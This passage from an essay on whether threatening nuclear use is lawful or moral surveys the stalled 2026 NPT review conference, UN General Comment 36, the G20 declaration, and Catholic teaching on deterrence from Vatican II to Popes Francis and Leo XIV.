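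The NPT's members have made no more progress. In May 2026 their review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The conference president said a very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Negotiators had already deleted a paragraph on extended deterrence and the stationing of nuclear weapons with allies, InDepthNews reported. A final document would therefore probably have done little to restrict threats made on an ally's behalf.

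### Two statements outside the treaties

In October 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life. General Comment 36, the committee's guidance on that right, adds that either may be a crime under international law. An earlier draft called threats only "prima facie" incompatible. According to a UN record of the drafting, one member objected that this wording would allow someone to find a particular threat acceptable on closer analysis, and the final text omits it.

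The committee went further than the Court, which had held that the law of armed conflict, not the covenant alone, determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. The committee's guidance isn't binding, but the covenant binds the states that have ratified it, including every nuclear-armed state except China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*. The committee based its position on the indiscriminate effects of nuclear weapons. These effects explain why a strike would violate the right to life, but condemning the threat as well requires a further premise, such as the Court's rule that if a use of force would be illegal, so is threatening it.

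Six nuclear-armed states, including Russia, joined the G20's declaration of November 2022, which called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". G20 leaders repeated the sentence in New Delhi in 2023, but none of the six gave up deterrence. They presumably took "threat" to mean other countries' threats, or aggressive ones, and not their own deterrents. The declaration created no legal duty, but it let China and India signal disapproval to Moscow without naming Russia.

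### Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has probably examined nuclear threats in more detail than any other religious body, and its position has changed. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide assembly of bishops, condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities but not keeping weapons to deter an attack. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the UN that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, but not as an end in itself.

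The American bishops applied this to their own country in a pastoral letter of May 1983, *The Challenge of Peace*. They ruled out attacks on cities, even after an enemy had destroyed American ones. They saw no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, and they doubted that anyone could keep one limited. They accepted the wrongful intentions principle, writing that deterrence may not include the intention to strike indiscriminately or disproportionately. Yet they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", provided that it served only to prevent nuclear use by others, did not seek superiority and led towards disarmament.

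These positions are hard to combine. If nearly every use is wrong, and nobody may intend a wrongful use, there is very little a government may threaten to do. The Reagan administration assured the bishops that it did not target Soviet civilians as such. The bishops noted an estimate that American plans included sixty military targets in Moscow alone, so an attack on them could kill as many civilians as an attack on the city. They avoided an outright contradiction by not condemning every conceivable nuclear strike, which in theory left a government free to intend the permissible ones. But they never identified a strike that would be both permissible and frightening enough to deter, and neither have the nuclear states in their legal case.

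In November 1983 the French bishops argued in *Gagner la paix* ("Winning the Peace") that threatening a nuclear strike is not the same as carrying one out, and should not be judged as if it were. They thought a country facing blackmail might choose the threat as a lesser evil than surrender. In effect, they rejected the principle that the American bishops had accepted six months earlier.

Pope Francis ended the Catholic Church's conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence. In November 2017 he told a Vatican conference on nuclear weapons that, given the risk of accidental detonation, "the threat of their use, as well as their very possession" deserved firm condemnation. The Holy See had ratified the prohibition treaty that September, on the day it opened for signature. In Hiroshima in 2019 Francis repeated that possessing nuclear weapons is immoral.

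His appeal to the danger of accidents is closer to McMahan's principle about risk than to the American bishops' principle about intentions. It also avoids the bishops' difficulty, because a state without nuclear weapons need not form any intention about using them. But it gives a nuclear-armed government little guidance on what to do while its rivals remain armed.

John Paul had accepted deterrence only as a stage on the way to disarmament, so Francis did not necessarily contradict him. *La vocazione di pace dei cristiani*, an Italian Catholic editorial in Interris, argues that governments have plainly abandoned the shared goal of gradual, supervised disarmament that once justified keeping a sufficient deterrent. If they have, the condition John Paul set for accepting deterrence is no longer met.

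In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged the United States and Russia to renew the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, which was due to expire the next day, and to replace the logic of fear with a shared ethic, according to Cumhuriyet's *Papa'dan, ABD ve Rusya'ya çağrı*. Anews' *Pope Leo XIV urges world to break ‘ideological and economic chains’* (2026) reported that in November he called for an end to the arms race but reaffirmed governments' right to legitimate defence. The nuclear states base their threats on the same right. Leo also wants international bodies strong enough to intervene and protect the oppressed, but no existing body could reliably protect a country from a nuclear-armed attacker.
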